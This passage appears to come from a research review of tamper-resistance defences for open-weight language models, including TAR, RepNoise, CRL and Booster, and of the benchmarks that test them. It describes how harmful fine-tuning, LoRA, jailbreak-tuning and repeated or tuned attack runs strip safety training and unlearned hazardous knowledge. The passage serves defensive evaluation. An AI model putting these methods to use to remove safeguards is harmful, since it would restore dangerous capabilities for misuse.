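On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, one full fine-tuning attack succeeded 56.0% of the time after ordinary safety training and 18.2% of the time after PATCHER. When the attacker used a different collection of harmful examples, PATCHER lowered the rate on the same benchmark only from 76.1% to 71.4%. Against LoRA, it lowered the average rate by 6.5 points. The protection therefore depended heavily on the attacker's data as well as on the fine-tuning method.

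The same paper describes AntiDote, a 2025 defence that takes the opposite approach by training a model against harmful adapters generated by a second network. The obvious next experiment is to train against both adapters and full fine-tuning, which neither method does.

Kuo and colleagues' combination of TAR and ART, which covers full fine-tuning and refusal edits, is the closest thing to a test of training on several routes. Fine-tuning succeeded 43.0% of the time against the combination, compared with 50.4% against TAR alone. The refusal edit succeeded on 67% of requests, slightly more often than against ART alone. The combination gave the model some resistance to both attacks, but an attacker could still choose the edit, which succeeded more often.

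Data filtering did better against unseen kinds of attack, although it involves no training against attacks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood full fine-tuning and LoRA, and they resisted attacks on their activations about as well as models with circuit breaking did. However, that result concerns knowledge the models lack. For refusal, the evidence so far points more to a growing list of specific fixes than to general robustness. Each defence helps mainly against attacks similar to those its developers trained on, and sometimes only on certain models.

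## How much resistance survives when many attacks are tried

Testers tried only a few attacks on most of the defences described so far, at settings chosen in advance. Someone attacking a downloaded model can repeat an attack, change its settings or switch to another, and keep whichever altered model works best. Several groups have tried to test defences this way and found much less resistance than the developers had reported.

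### The same attacks, run five times

Qi and colleagues reran three of TAR's original attacks with the data in five random orders, using the developers' released model, code and settings. In the best run of each attack, the model answered more than 60% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, so the developers had measured correctly, but they had seen only one result from a very wide range.

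Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise in the same way. Its developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code never shuffled the examples and always chose the model's most probable next token, so repeating a test would give the same result. With shuffling, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as an undefended model after an attack, at two of the three learning rates. The attacks also worked more reliably against both defences when run with the same settings on standard training software.

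A defender gains little by making an attack unreliable. If a run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker who repeats it until it works pays on average

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

so a defence that makes two runs in three fail only triples the price. A few failures are also weak evidence for a tester. The probability that $n$ independent runs all fail is $(1-p)^n$, so an attack that works half the time still fails three times in a row 12.5% of the time. A tester needs 29 failures in a row to be 95% confident that an attack works less than 10% of the time. Even at 10%, the attacker needs only ten runs on average.

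### The reply from TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues found two faults in their own work. One was that the ordinary text TAR trains a model to keep handling normally contained a lot of the biology the model was supposed to lose. This weakness showed up without any tampering. The first released model scored about 25% on the hazardous biology questions in the usual exam format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full replies. The weakness disappeared after Tamirisa and colleagues removed the contaminated text and retrained the model.

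The other fault was in a data-loading library, which replaced the random seeds TAR's developers had set with a default one. The test attacks therefore presented their data in orders that the simulated attacks had already used, which gave TAR an unfair advantage. After fixing this, the developers saw the same variation at 1,000 steps that Qi and colleagues had seen. At 500 steps, the attacker's loss stayed high in nearly all of their attacks, whatever the data order. They had originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but in the abstract of the paper's latest version they claim "hundreds of steps" instead of thousands.

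This candid reply explains why the original results looked so consistent, but the narrower claim is still doubtful. The 26 attacks in the revised evaluation don't include the more stable version of fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues designed, which consistently broke the safeguard at 1,000 steps. In the later comparison of ten defences at different learning rates, TAR also broke in only 66 steps.

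### Damage before any attack

The corrected TAR model was worse than the first at answering harmless biology questions. When Qi and colleagues asked it "What is microbiology?" and similar questions, it often replied with nonsense. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts the replies less well. Perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one.

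They also ran a wider set of tests than TAR's developers had. The last two rows give the share of harmful requests each model answered, so a lower figure is better there.

| | No defence | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
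| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The biology safeguard also made the model answer more harmful requests of other kinds, possibly because the extra training had eroded its ordinary refusals.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

Repeating an attack accounts for chance, but the attacker can also choose the attack and its settings. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues varied both on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 that other groups had hardened. Six of the nine attacks fine-tune a model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one disturbs its internal representations while it runs. An automatic search tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, for a total of 7,560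 trials.

From each search they kept the highest StrongREJECT score that stayed within their utility cap, a loss of at most a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without the cap, the most harmful version of one Qwen model had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. (Picking the highest of many noisy scores probably overstates the harm a little, for defended and undefended models alike.)

Every model's worst StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller test with 30 trials per search. A LoRA attack scored 0.93 on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, compared with 0.83 on the 8-billion-weight version. The larger model may have scored higher partly because it writes better answers, since StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing ones.

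Full fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 across the 21 models and LoRA averaged 0.81, so adapters had no general advantage. LoRA did better in the matched pair of attacks against TAR, but that pair used one group of settings, whereas this search could tune the settings for each method. Quite possibly, much of LoRA's advantage in that pair came from the settings. A type of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with ideas from jailbreak prompts, was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84.

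None of the nine attacks in TamperBench removes the refusal direction. The benchmark therefore compares several kinds of fine-tuning well, but it doesn't show how fine-tuning compares with the direct edits that need the least compute.

### What the defences achieved

TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, the clearest reduction among the five hardened models. But before any attack, the TAR model scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of this 27-point gap to answers in the wrong format and the rest to incorrect answers.

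Some of the lower harmfulness may come from the same damage. A model that has lost much of its ability will give vaguer and less convincing harmful answers, which lowers its StrongREJECT score even if it never refuses. The utility cap doesn't correct for this because it is relative to the defended model's own score, so an attack on TAR only had to keep MMLU-Pro above about 0.16.

CRL, the defence that looked most promising against an unfamiliar LoRA attack, made almost no difference against harmful attacks in the wider search. The average score across these attacks was 0.85 with or without CRL, and the worst was 0.87 with it and 0.88 without it. CRL helped against fine-tuning on harmless data, lowering the average from 0.35 to 0.26, which could be useful to people who adapt a model with no harmful intent.

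The conclusion of the TamperBench paper has changed too. An earlier abstract by Hossain and colleagues singled out Triplet as a leading defence, but the current abstract no longer mentions it and reports that defences largely fail against these searches. (Triplet is probably an older name for CRL.)

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the settings from each defence's original paper. Four of the defences, including CRL, left average harmfulness after the attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models already trained as assistants. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet harmfulness after the attacks still averaged at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

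### Defences tuned against a weakened attack

A defence's developer could object that settings chosen for one model may not suit another. Hossain and colleagues tested this objection on a version of TAR and on Booster, which tries to reduce the effect of harmful training steps. They first made the LoRA attack much weaker, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They then searched for the defence settings that best withstood the strongest form of this weak attack, and searched for new attacks on the tuned models.

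Tuning often helped against the weak attack. Booster lowered the attack's score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. The version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on another Llama model. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also did less damage to general knowledge. But the full-strength LoRA attack scored at least 0.82 against every version.

The weakened attack resembles an accident, such as a user training briefly on data that contains a few harmful examples. Booster's result on Qwen suggests that a well-tuned defence can sometimes prevent that kind of accident. It gives no reason to expect the defence to stop someone who trains on harmful data deliberately. Because Booster's two results differ, a developer would need to test each model separately.

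### Measuring the whole course of an attack

A test that scores a model only before and after fine-tuning can't distinguish a safeguard that fails at step 50 from one that fails at step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured models every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps. Their summary score, the tamper resistance integral, is in effect

$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

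where $T$ is the length of the attack. $S(t)$ is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong after $t$ steps, and $C(t)$ is its average accuracy on three general tests. (The published formula omits the division by $T$, but the reported scores only make sense with it.)

Multiplying safety and usefulness at each step prevents a model from scoring well by being safe and useful at different times. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then fully useful but completely unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average usefulness are both 0.5, and the product of those averages is 0.25. The integral of the stepwise product is zero, because the model is never safe and useful at once.

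TAR came last of the eleven models, scoring 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. The safety figure means it got about 8% of the hazardous questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it often gave no recognisable answer. The high safety score therefore mostly reflects a broken model, and multiplying it by capability correctly penalises the model.

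A model that stayed at guessing level on hazardous biology and kept 65% accuracy elsewhere would score $0.75 \times 0.65 \approx 0.49$. The highest score was 0.358, for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which wasn't specially hardened. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen synthetic training data may explain its robustness. The integral doesn't distinguish a model that resisted the attack from one that never knew much biology.

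Small differences in the ranking mean little. Each test used only 100 questions, so an accuracy score has a standard error of up to 0.05. Changing the number of examples in each training step lowered an undefended Llama 3.1 model's score from 0.314 to 0.292. A Llama 3 model hardened with latent adversarial training, which trains a model while disturbing its activations, beat the undefended Llama 3.1 model by 0.005. That difference could easily be chance, though Dahlgren and Muhamed describe it as outperforming the baseline.

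All the attacks used full fine-tuning, and the main score averages over the attacks and over time. An attacker can save the model at every step and keep the best copy, so the safeguard's worst result at any step matters more to security than its average over time. The average is more relevant to how much effort an attack takes, but measurements every 100 steps are too far apart to show when a weak safeguard fails.

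### Tampering as a test for hidden abilities

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. They trained Llama 3 with eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions from each, and added the developers' released TAR model. They attacked all 65 models with five ways of searching for prompts and six kinds of tampering, including pruning, changes to activations, LoRA and full fine-tuning. They also attacked nine ready-made versions of Llama 3, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them.

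For each unlearning method they calculated a score that subtracts lost utility from removed knowledge:

$$\frac{\text{fall in WMDP accuracy} - \text{fall in utility}}{\text{original WMDP accuracy} - \text{guessing}}$$

A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on hazardous biology and has lost no utility. TAR's accuracy on WMDP fell by 0.42, but its utility fell by 0.38, so its score was $(0.42 - 0.38)/0.45 \approx 0.09$. Half of the utility measure is a conversation test, on which TAR scored 0.12 and the undefended model scored 0.78.

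The table gives WMDP biology accuracy for the best version of each method, along with the unlearning score.

| | Before attacks | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
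| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

In prompt-only tests, Representation Rerouting appeared to have removed almost all the hazardous knowledge, but tampering brought most of it back in sixteen training steps. That is very little training for teaching a model biology, which strongly suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

Che and colleagues argue that tampering is also useful for testing models whose weights stay private. Testers can never try every prompt, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst that any prompt could produce. Engineers handle a similar problem by testing buildings under heavier loads than they expect. The best tampering attack beat the best prompt attack for all eight unlearning methods, which supports using tampering results as a cautious estimate of what prompts could do. But they aren't a guaranteed upper limit, because the best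 prompt attack did slightly better on the undefended model.

TAR's 36% is close to the average its developers reported, but far below what Qi and colleagues got from the released model. Even a test with eleven kinds of attack can miss one that works, and Che and colleagues' fine-tuning may have been too short or started too abruptly to break TAR.

### Claimed and independently tested resistance

According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but in other researchers' tests, the best safeguards added after pretraining withstand only several hundred training steps.

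The gap is real but may be smaller than it sounds, because these figures use different units. A training step usually covers a batch of examples, so with 32 examples per batch, 10,000 examples take only about 310 steps. Hossain and colleagues restate both figures in steps, which makes the gap look bigger. For TAR, both figures are in steps, and the claim shrank from 5,000 to 500.

Casper and colleagues also point out that no testing framework covers the full range of tampering. Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning and have rarely tested hardened models against other methods, such as merging them with another model or storing their weights at lower precision. Testing every combination would take too many resources, and nobody yet knows which tests are redundant.

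### What a credible claim has to state

A claim of resistance should list the kinds of attack that testers tried and the kinds they left out. It should also give the budget for each in enough detail to compare the attacks, including the number of steps, the number of examples per step, the kind of data and the compute used.

A claim of resistance should state the number of attempts, counting both repeated runs and different settings. Kuo and colleagues found that the measured success of refusal edits rose as they allowed more attempts. The claim should also report both the worst result, which matters for deliberate attacks, and the average, which matters more for accidents.

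Utility belongs in the claim at three points: before the defence, after the defence and after the attack. Qi and colleagues recommend measuring it on a wide range of tasks, repeating every test with different random seeds and designing attacks specifically for the defence in question. For TAR's biology safeguard, a claim along these lines might look like this:

| | TAR's biology safeguard |
|---|---|
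| Routes in the developers' tests | Full fine-tuning in 24 attacks, LoRA in 2 |
| Routes in other researchers' tests | Pruning and changes to activations, without success |
| Untested | Removing the refusal direction |
| Budget and attempts | 500 steps, three runs of each attack |
| Average hazardous accuracy after attacks | 35.2% |
| Worst case | Above 60% in others' tests, including the best of five runs at 1,000 steps |
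| General knowledge, before and after the defence | 65.7%, 55.0% |
| School mathematics, before and after the defence | 74.4%, 4.8% |
| Utility after an attack | Low whenever the safeguard holds |

Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.
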